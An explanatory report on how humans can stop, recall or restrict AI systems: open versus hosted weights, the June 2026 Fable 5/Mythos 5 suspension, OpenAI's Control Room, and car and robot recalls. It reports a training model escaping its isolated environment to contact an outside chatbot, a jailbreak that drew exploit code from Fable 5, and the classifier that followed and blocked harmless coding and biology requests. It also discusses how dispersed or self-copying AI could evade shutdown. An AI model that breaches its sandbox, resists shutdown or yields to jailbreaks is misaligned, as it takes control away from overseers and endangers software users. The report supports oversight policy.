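# Keeping humans in control of AI machines: recall, restrictions and limits on distribution

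## Why AI that has spread is hard to take back

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations must agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" to support this principle. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts should check how they manage those risks. AI should also serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency.

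The call drew on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. The institute said it was highly uncertain, but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. American support for a compact looks doubtful. President Donald Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

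To control an AI system that is already in use, people must notice the problem, have time to act, and have a working means of stopping the system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people and institutions must be able to assess what AI systems can do, recognise a dangerous process, and act while intervention still works. They write the shortfall as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), the capability of AI at a given time minus society's capacity to control it. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, as they concede, so nobody can calculate G. The formula still helps show that G can grow while the AI stays the same, because a developer that hands out copies of a model gives up much of its capacity to stop it.

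How much control a company gives up when it releases an AI model depends on where the model runs. The company can switch off AI in its own data centre, but AI on millions of privately owned devices, or in a file that anyone can copy, may be impossible to take back.

### Where a model runs

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The provider of a *hosted model* keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model over the internet, so it can cut off access. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 relied on that ability.

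The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights for anyone to download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to release such models safely, describes them as having "no undo button", because people can keep copying and redistributing the weights indefinitely. The developer can't recall or repair the copies people already have. It can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch to it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have already retrained many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

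Running a finished model, which is called *inference*, needs far less hardware than making one through training. The largest training runs use data centres full of AI chips, which are processors built to train or run large models, not the graphics cards found in home computers. Policymakers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it used, and a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. If a government closed every training centre, no new models would appear, but finished models would keep running wherever people had the files and enough hardware for inference.

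Steinberg (2025), in *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products, And Out of Regulatory Reach*, describes a bracelet that listens to its wearer's conversations, smart glasses with a built-in assistant, and a partnership between OpenAI and the toymaker Mattel. Steinberg objects that no single American regulator covers such products, but whether their AI can be taken back depends more on where the model runs. If a toy sends every question to its maker's server, the maker can disable the AI in every toy sold by turning off the server, whereas a robot that stores its model's weights on board will keep working.

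### The argument from dispersal

The argument that AI is hard to take back once it has spread has five steps. Each step depends on a premise that may be false for a particular product.

1. Suppose that AI runs on a million devices and a government decides that it must stop. If the devices have *many owners*, no single decision stops them all. The premise is that the owners really control their machines. A manufacturer that rents out its robots, or keeps a working switch in each of them, is for this purpose one owner.
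2. Some owners will refuse, and others will never hear of the order, so the government has to find their devices itself. It cannot do that if the devices are in *unknown locations*. This premise fails where owners must register what they buy, as they do with cars.
3. The maker might disable a device without finding it, by sending a remote update, meaning a change to its software over a network. *Offline use* defeats this. The premise is that the device works without a connection, and a device that shuts down unless it receives a fresh permission every month does not meet it.
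4. Some devices therefore survive. Surviving toasters stay few and eventually break, but *perfect copying* lets people replace lost software with an identical version. Here the premise is that somebody can get the weights out and has hardware to run them. That is true by design of an open-weight model and much less certain of a sealed appliance.
5. All this assumes that the government gives the order in the first place. *Dependence* makes it hesitate. If hospitals, firms or families rely on the system and have no quick substitute, switching it off does harm of its own, and the people who would suffer that harm will resist.

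People can depend on an AI system even if it hasn't spread. A hosted model used by half the country's hospitals would be just as painful to turn off as one that had spread. Copying can make a difficult recall hopeless. If the systems couldn't be copied, some would still be missed because they had many owners, were in unknown locations or ran offline, but their number could only fall once sales stopped.

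Much of this reasoning appears in *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. Officials at Britain's Foreign Office had asked its author that question, and the post answers with the term "un-unpluggability" and six properties that produce it. *Rapidity* means that a system gains power or does damage before anyone can react. *Imperceptibility* means that people don't notice its growing power, or notice it but miss the danger. The other four properties take away the means of stopping the system. *Robustness* is the lack of any single point of failure, so stopping the system requires finding and dealing with every copy. *Dependence* is the fifth step above. *Defence* covers weapons, hacking, propaganda, legal protection and anything else that could deter or defeat an attempted shutdown. *Expansionism* is growth and replication, which can restore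 whatever an intervention removed.

The post argues by analogy and measures nothing, so it supports the claim that these obstacles are possible but gives little evidence of how large they are. It does usefully separate two questions that discussions of shutdown often confuse: whether an AI system would have a motive to resist its operators, and how the system could be stopped. The argument from dispersal concerns only the second question, and it would hold for a completely passive program, because people copy useful software without any prompting from it. The post guesses that dependence will be the first obstacle to cause trouble, and that users' emotional attachment may matter as much as economics.

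### What a 95% recall leaves behind

A recall that reaches 95% of a million devices leaves 50,000 in use. Whether that counts as success depends on the kind of harm. If every device does a little damage, the recall has removed 95% of it, and the rest will decline as the remaining machines wear out. But if a single device could cause a disaster, any of the 50,000 still in use could do so.

Suppose that a million people hold a copy of a file and 95% of them delete it. If each remaining holder gives a copy to one new person in every round of sharing, the number of copies doubles each round, and the 50,000 that remain grow past the original million in five rounds. A single surviving copy would take 20 rounds, since doubling it 20 times gives 1,048,576 copies. Deleting all but one copy, rather than 95% of them, therefore delays the file's return to a million copies by 15 rounds, which may not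 be long on the internet.

Removing a released model permanently would require deleting every copy, which is unlikely when many people hold one. If each of *n* holders deletes the file with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that no copy survives is *p* to the power *n*. With a million holders, each would need about a 99.99993% probability of deleting the file for there to be even a 50% chance of eliminating it. Real holders do not act independently, and those who keep their copies are likely to be the ones who want the model most.

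This calculation counts stored files, which do nothing until a computer runs them. Restoring a million running copies also requires the hardware to run them, which is why some proposals target chips instead of weights.

The operator of a hosted model can withdraw or restrict it for everyone with one decision, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. This works only if the operator is willing to act and nobody has stolen the weights.

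European law already separates stopping supply from getting products back. In the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), *withdrawal* is any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. *Recall* is any measure aiming to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, once the provider has made it available to "deployers". Only recall therefore applies to the installed base, meaning the devices or copies already in use when a rule takes effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but kept both definitions.

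The EU AI Act's definition of recall fits dispersed AI imperfectly. It covers systems made available to deployers, and the Act does not count a person who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer. On a literal reading, a robot sold only to families therefore falls outside the definition. Published weights raise a different difficulty. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that hosts its model can comply within the day, but one that has published the weights can only take down its own download page and ask everyone else to do the same. That might qualify as a recall, since the legal definition covers measures "aiming" at return or disablement, but most of the copies would still be in circulation.

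### Acting before the harm is known

AI is easier to control before it spreads, but societies rarely act that early with a new technology. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Habits, investments and interests have by then grown up around the technology, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

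The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The problem of acting late is worse for a published file than in Collingridge's account, where late control is expensive and slow but still possible. Some developments are easier to reverse than others (a government can close a data centre but cannot unpublish a method), and releasing weights is close to irreversible.

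*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, argues that the dilemma is less disabling in practice than it sounds. Industrial countries cut pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. They have also kept civil aviation and nuclear power remarkably safe despite poor knowledge of how rare disasters begin, partly because competent organisations run a fairly small number of facilities or highly standardised machines. Control has been harder where the risk depends on how large numbers of people use a versatile technology, such as firearms, because monitoring and enforcement are then decentralised and affect personal liberty. A hosted AI model seems closer to a nuclear plant in this respect, whereas a downloadable model, which many people can run for their own purposes, seems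 closer to a firearm.

Despite the good record, letting regulation lag and then catch up counts as a success, according to the article, only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. Car exhaust met that condition fairly well, but a release of model weights that turned out to be dangerous would not.

### The case for dispersal

There is a serious argument against giving a service a single off switch, which is that the service can then fail for all its users at once, through an accident, an attack or a bankruptcy. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a grave defect, as *Can't we just unplug it?* acknowledges, and they work hard to remove it. The redundancy that keeps a hospital's system running through a power cut also makes it hard to unplug.

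An operator that can switch off an AI for a million people could also do so by mistake, for profit or under pressure from a government. Burnham wants elected governments to shape the future of AI, and Trump would leave the matter to a strong president. Somebody who trusts neither has a reason to want copies of a model that are out of reach of both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) credits open weights with unique benefits for research and customisation, but warns that a model's risks spread internationally and irreversibly once its weights are released.

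Collingridge also gives this side some support. He distrusted large, capital-intensive technologies with long lead times, such as nuclear power, because a society that has sunk so much money into one finds it hard to change course. Genus and Stirling explain that a system of many small units keeps more options open. By that standard, many small machines are a more flexible choice than a giant data centre. Part of the apparent conflict with the argument from dispersal arises because the two address different questions. Collingridge was asking how easily a society can move to something else, and people can abandon small machines one by one with little difficulty. A recall requires everyone to abandon them, which is harder.

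Redundancy is possible without giving up recall. Several independent companies, each hosting its own model and able to turn it off, would protect users against the failure of any one company. This does less for people who fear a government that can pressure every host at once. Only copies in private hands would protect them, but such copies also make a dangerous model hard to recall. The case for dispersal seems strong for a model that can do little damage, since being unable to recall it would do almost no harm. The case weakens as the worst thing a single user could do with the model gets worse.

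### The policy options

The available policies act at different points. Withdrawal orders stop further supply, and recalls target what people already have. A sales ban takes effect before there are many products in use to recall. Export licences require a company to get permission before it sends weights or hardware abroad. Limits on chips restrict who can train or run large models. A hardware lock is a mechanism in a chip that reports the chip's location, limits what it may run, or stops it unless permission is renewed. Such locks would keep a means of control inside machines after they are sold. Governments adopted several of the existing measures for other reasons, including child safety and national security.

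## Withdrawing a hosted model: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale worldwide, with safeguards meant to block risky cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Three days later the US government ordered the company to keep both versions from foreigners, and by the end of that day no customer anywhere could use either.

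The government was worried about hacking, not about an AI that had escaped human control, but the episode is the fullest test so far of how quickly a company can withdraw a widely used AI system.

### From release to return

The dispute began at Amazon, whose cloud business sells access to Anthropic's models. Amazon researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to press reports that Nolan (2026) gathers in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*.

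The two accounts of the next day differ, and both come from interested parties. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat.

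Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm, Washington time. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any export or transfer of either model to any "foreign person", wherever located, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Even Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

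Lutnick partly relented on 26 June with a second letter that exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, though he kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

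Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

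Mythos has never gone on general sale, but more organisations can now apply for it. In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security. In October it merged Project Glasswing into a verification programme with three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the least restricted level is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank networks, and that Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government. The latest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The licence requirement lasted 18 days, but Anthropic was vetting organisations before the order and still does.

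### Why the shutdown took only hours

An operator withdraws a hosted model by setting its own servers to refuse requests for it. The operator doesn't have to find the customers or change anything on their machines, and customers who ignore the announcement lose access too.

Many companies had built Claude into their own software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to search their internal tools, sales platforms and suppliers' products for hidden connections to the two models. Clients needed to do this to stay within the law and keep their businesses running, but the shutdown didn't depend on it, because a forgotten connection to Fable 5 stopped getting answers.

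Withdrawing a hosted model has the same effect as recalling it, because customers hold no copies. They do keep what the model has produced, so anyone who used the jailbreak to find a vulnerability on 10 June still knew about it on 13 June.

The shutdown was also broader than the order required. Lutnick had restricted access for foreigners, but Anthropic cut off Americans too because it couldn't tell them apart. Anthropic's tests of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, suggest that checking customers in advance allows finer control. The company ran the model on simulated multistage cyberattacks 50 times under the safeguards for each type of customer. The safeguards for ordinary customers blocked every run at the first prompt. Those for the first level of verified access blocked 46 runs, and the other four succeeded. Those for the second level blocked none, and the model completed 34 runs, Help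 Net Security reports. An operator can set such limits for each customer and change them later only while the model stays on servers the operator controls.

### Whether the jailbreak justified it

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, but it cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Sacks publicly said the jailbreak was the reason. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

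In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be grounds for recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that this standard would prevent any company from releasing a new frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. Anthropic later reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If these results are correct, switching off Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic was testing its own product, but Amazon and the government could check the results because they concern specific vulnerabilities.

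A better argument for the government than the jailbreak itself is that an official who learns of a first gap in the safeguards three days after release can't know how much wider it will get. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from that ability, and Anthropic concedes that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak one day, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

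However, waiting is less risky with a hosted model than with any other kind of AI. Anthropic was keeping 30 days of customer data to help detect misuse, and it could have shut the model down within hours if something worse had appeared. These measures would not help if nobody noticed the misuse in time, or if an attacker needed only an afternoon to do harm. The order still looks disproportionate on the public evidence, but proof that a hostile group was already exploiting the jailbreak would change that.

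Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts. In June, the two sides had no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could discover it.

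### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The US had long used export controls to restrict chips and other computing hardware. This was the first time it had used them to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It is doubtful whether the law allows this.

American rules define an export mainly as sending an item out of the country. They also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export". When a user in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the user receives an answer, but the weights remain on the server. On a narrow reading, nobody has exported the model. The case for a broader reading is that an adversary who can use a model gets much of the benefit of owning it, and that some answers, such as working attack code, may themselves be technology worth controlling.

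Lutnick's letter reportedly relied on controls based on how a foreign military-intelligence service might use an item. Those rules help explain why the government might restrict a model, but they don't settle whether a model is exported when it answers a question.

Earlier and pending measures suggest that it is at least unclear whether existing law covers remote access. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule for advanced closed models required licences for exporting their weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but never formally repealed it, according to the National Law Review. ModernAction's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* describes a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would add remote access to the activities that the main export control statute regulates. The bill would be largely unnecessary if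 the statute already plainly covered remote access, although legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that the government claims to have.

Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. If a court later rules that hosted access is not an export, the Commerce Department will no longer be able to force a withdrawal this way, though the operator will still be able to withdraw a model.

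### What the shutdown cost

Customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, without notice. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. The harm was probably smaller than one might expect from the number of users, because Anthropic's previous models still worked and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too little time for many organisations to come to depend on it.

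Network defenders also lost a tool. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, urged the government to reverse the restrictions, arguing that they hurt defenders more than attackers. Their argument is strongest for Mythos 5, because the organisations that lost it were ones Anthropic had chosen for defensive work.

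The order drew attention abroad to who can shut off a hosted model. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France had lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. The National Law Review reports that Macron warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt both the American companies that sell AI and the economies that build on it. Other European politicians called for "sovereign AI", models and computing infrastructure that their own countries control.

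If Macron is right, each use of the switch gives customers a reason to move to models it can't turn off, such as the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. There is little evidence that the June shutdown had this effect. In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But that figure doesn't show whether their share rose after the shutdown, and Chinese models also attract users by being cheaper. It also excludes downloads, because OpenRouter sends requests to hosted models.

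### OpenAI's 35-second switch

Anthropic's shutdown took hours, but an operator can build a system that stops a model faster. On 9 November OpenAI announced *Control Room*, a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. It covers research work, such as training and testing, where a model may act for long periods with nobody watching each step. OpenAI has separate tools for taking down the models that customers use.

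Control Room gives each research job an identification number, as Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to cancel that permission. The rest of the job's code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. Cancellation takes effect after a delay because the system temporarily stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request.

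The 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. In September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its isolated environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A faster switch would have saved little of that time unless OpenAI had also settled in advance who decides to stop a run and on what grounds.

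A company may also decline to use its switch. If Sacks's account is accurate, Amodei declined on 12 June until a legal order arrived. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress introduced in July, would require AI companies to keep a working means of stopping, slowing or suspending their models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Having such a means doesn't ensure that a company will use it when it should.

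A switch on a company's own servers also cannot stop a model running elsewhere, whether a thief has stolen the weights or the model has copied itself to outside machines. A stolen copy would run without requesting permission from Control Room, although the thief would need enough AI chips to run it and might prefer not to share it.

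## Recalling machines already sold: cars, robots and household devices

A car or robot that runs its AI on board keeps working when the manufacturer cuts off access to its servers. To stop or repair such machines, the manufacturer has to reach each one. Manufacturers once had to persuade every owner to visit a workshop, but many can now send a remote update instead. Remote recalls can reach far more machines, but they also give whoever controls the updates power over the fleet.

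### Workshop repairs and remote updates

An American vehicle recall begins when the manufacturer or the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a safety standard. The manufacturer files a report that identifies the vehicles, describes the problem and sets out a free remedy. It must notify owners by first-class post within 60 days, and again later if the remedy isn't ready by then. It then reports how many vehicles it has repaired, every quarter for two years and once a year for three more, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). These rules exist for road safety rather than control of AI, and they cover faulty airbags as well as faulty driving software.

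Owners can ignore the letter, and many do. NHTSA measures the result with a simple formula:

Completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

A vehicle counts as remedied if a mechanic inspects it and finds that it needs no repair. For recalls issued between 2018 and 2022, thirteen large manufacturers had an average completion rate of 62.1% by the fifth quarter of reporting.

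Where the oldest car in a recall was at most three years old, the average completion rate was 84%. NHTSA suggests that new cars go back to franchised dealers for servicing and warranty repairs, while older ones change hands and their owners lose contact with the dealer. (Its summary table gives 34% for recalls whose oldest car was four to nine years old and 63% for those with older cars, but its figures by model year make sense only if those two rows were swapped by mistake.) Completion rates were roughly 80% when owners heard within 60 days that a remedy was available, and roughly 50% when they heard after a year. A government that recalled household robots ten years after they went on sale would probably have similar trouble, because many would belong to people the maker had no record of.

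NHTSA doesn't separate workshop repairs from remote ones, so the closest comparison is with a single large recall. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to change Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, by remote update. It had updated 89.7% of them by the first quarterly report and 98.4% by the fifth, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That left 32,371 cars without the repair, compared with about 770,000 if the recall had only matched the 62.1% average.

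The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of remote updates, because most of the Teslas were fairly new. Even so, 98.4% is well above the 84% average for the newest cars, and the recall included some cars built as early as 2012. Manufacturers supplied both sets of figures, and NHTSA has little means of checking them.

By the end of 2025, 23,728 Teslas, 1.2% of the total, still lacked the update. Tesla had not deducted any cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, so some of these are probably wrecks. Others may rarely connect to a network, or their owners may never have installed the update.

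More recalls are likely to be carried out by remote update. NHTSA officials told the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they were seeing a growing number of recalls that could be fixed this way. Faults in AI systems are often in the software, though a mechanical defect such as a cracked axle will still need a mechanic.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot steers a car within its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people.

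Many of the drivers had time to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the driver would have seen it for at least five seconds before the crash. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road.

Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but on 5 December 2023 it agreed to a recall. It planned to start sending the update a week later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). By then 28 months had passed since the investigation opened. The remote update shortened only the last stage, and a regulator dealing with a faster-moving danger would have to shorten the investigation too.

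The update checked drivers' attention more strictly and made some warnings larger. It also suspended drivers from Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether these changes were adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had found 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update.

In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA raised further concerns. When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. Another change dealt with drivers who cancelled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. In cars already sold, this change was off by default, and drivers could turn it on or off even while moving.

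The 20 crashes don't establish that the update failed, because NHTSA did not yet know how far the updated cars had driven with Autopilot on and had asked Tesla for the mileage. The camera test and the optional setting are better evidence that the remedy was weak. The 98.4% completion rate counts every car that received the new software, even if the update left much of the danger in place.

Tesla also adjusted one of the changes after sending it out, altering how sensitively the car checked attention just after the driver switched Autopilot on. A company can strengthen or weaken a software repair with its next update, whereas a new part fitted by a mechanic usually stays in the car. *AI Is Getting Physical — and the Law Can't Keep Up* (Becher, 2025) reports a proposal from Neil Sahota, who advises the United Nations on AI, that regulators treat updates after sale as new product releases. This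 might help, but approval could delay urgent repairs.

A manufacturer with a connected fleet may still miss harm its machines cause. Tesla received crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device deployed, and NHTSA calculates that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes American police record.

### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Alphabet, owns its cars, so it doesn't have to persuade customers to have them fixed. Its August 2025 software release caused some cars that had stopped for a school bus to set off again before the bus turned off its flashing lights or folded away its stop sign. The software had classified the cars as being in the bus's way.

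The first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It filed the recall on 10 December and had nobody to notify.

The completion rate was therefore 100%, but Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars and said most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after the company finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has greatly improved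 how its cars behave near school buses and has received no citations since March.

Waymo has been quicker to restrict its cars than to repair them. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, with nobody inside, detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down but did not stop. The same day, the company changed its maps and bad-weather rules to restrict all 3,791 cars in its driverless fleet from driving where and when such floods were likely. It was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the recall in May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

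Construction zones have proved harder. On 18 May seven cars drove into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco, and Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. It updated 3,871 cars between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways over a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company halted freeway driving throughout the US. It also issued a new recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

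Keeping a car off freeways is easier than repairing its software, because the operator only needs to know where the freeways are, while a repair must get the software to recognise every arrangement of cones and signs that a road crew might put out. A government that urgently needed to stop a dangerous machine could settle for a restriction, and Waymo imposed two within about a day. But Waymo bears the lost revenue itself, whereas a manufacturer that disabled machines its customers had paid for would face complaints, refund claims and probably lawsuits, so it might wait for an official order.

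### Who can order a recall

American regulators have less power over AI in the home than over AI in cars. Becher notes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission can recall a toy that overheats, but not one that encourages a child to become unhealthily attached to it. The Federal Trade Commission can fine a toymaker for misleading customers about data collection, but cannot regulate how its toys talk to children.

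European authorities have wider powers. Under Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, a national authority that suspects an AI system of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, or less if another product law sets a shorter limit. If the operator fails to act, the authority can restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system itself.

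This power has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments of July 2026 did not change that date, but they postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI. These now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Authorities can already order a recall under the Act, but for now there are fewer rules that a product could break.

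The Act's definition of recall seems to leave out robots sold only to families. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, partly makes up for this by letting authorities order the recall of dangerous consumer products. Under both laws, authorities give orders to the company and get no connection of their own to the machines. If the company cannot update the machines remotely, it has to write to its customers and depend on them to respond.

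### Who else could use the switch

A channel that lets a manufacturer repair or disable a whole fleet is also useful to a hostile government, a criminal or a dishonest employee. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested two electric buses underground, away from outside signals. It found that Yutong, the Chinese manufacturer of one bus, had remote access to it for software updates and diagnostics, including to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter said the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, made by the Dutch company VDL, could not receive software updates remotely.

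Ruter had found a capability in ordinary vehicle software, not an attack, and the software was not AI. The finding still illustrates the choice that a buyer of AI machines faces. Yutong could repair a dangerous fault in all its connected buses at once, while VDL would have to arrange for somebody to work on each bus. But Yutong's access is also more dangerous if the company, or a government able to pressure it, turns hostile. A bus operator could cut the mobile connection, but it would then lose the remote repairs too. The American ban on new foreign-made mobile robots raises the same problem, and comes with a waiver for updates to existing robots.

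An outsider can also gain control of the switch. In February 2026 The Verge, a technology news site, reported that Sammy Azdoufal had gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries, all made by the Chinese company DJI. He had only wanted to drive his own vacuum with a games controller. DJI's servers did not properly check which machines he was allowed to access, so he could control other people's vacuums, see and hear through the machines' cameras and microphones, and view floor plans of the owners' homes.

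Working alone, Azdoufal had reached more than twice as many machines as Waymo updated in its school-bus recall, but he reported the problem and did no damage. DJI quickly fixed the vacuums through the same kind of connection that had exposed them, using automatic updates that required nothing from the owners.

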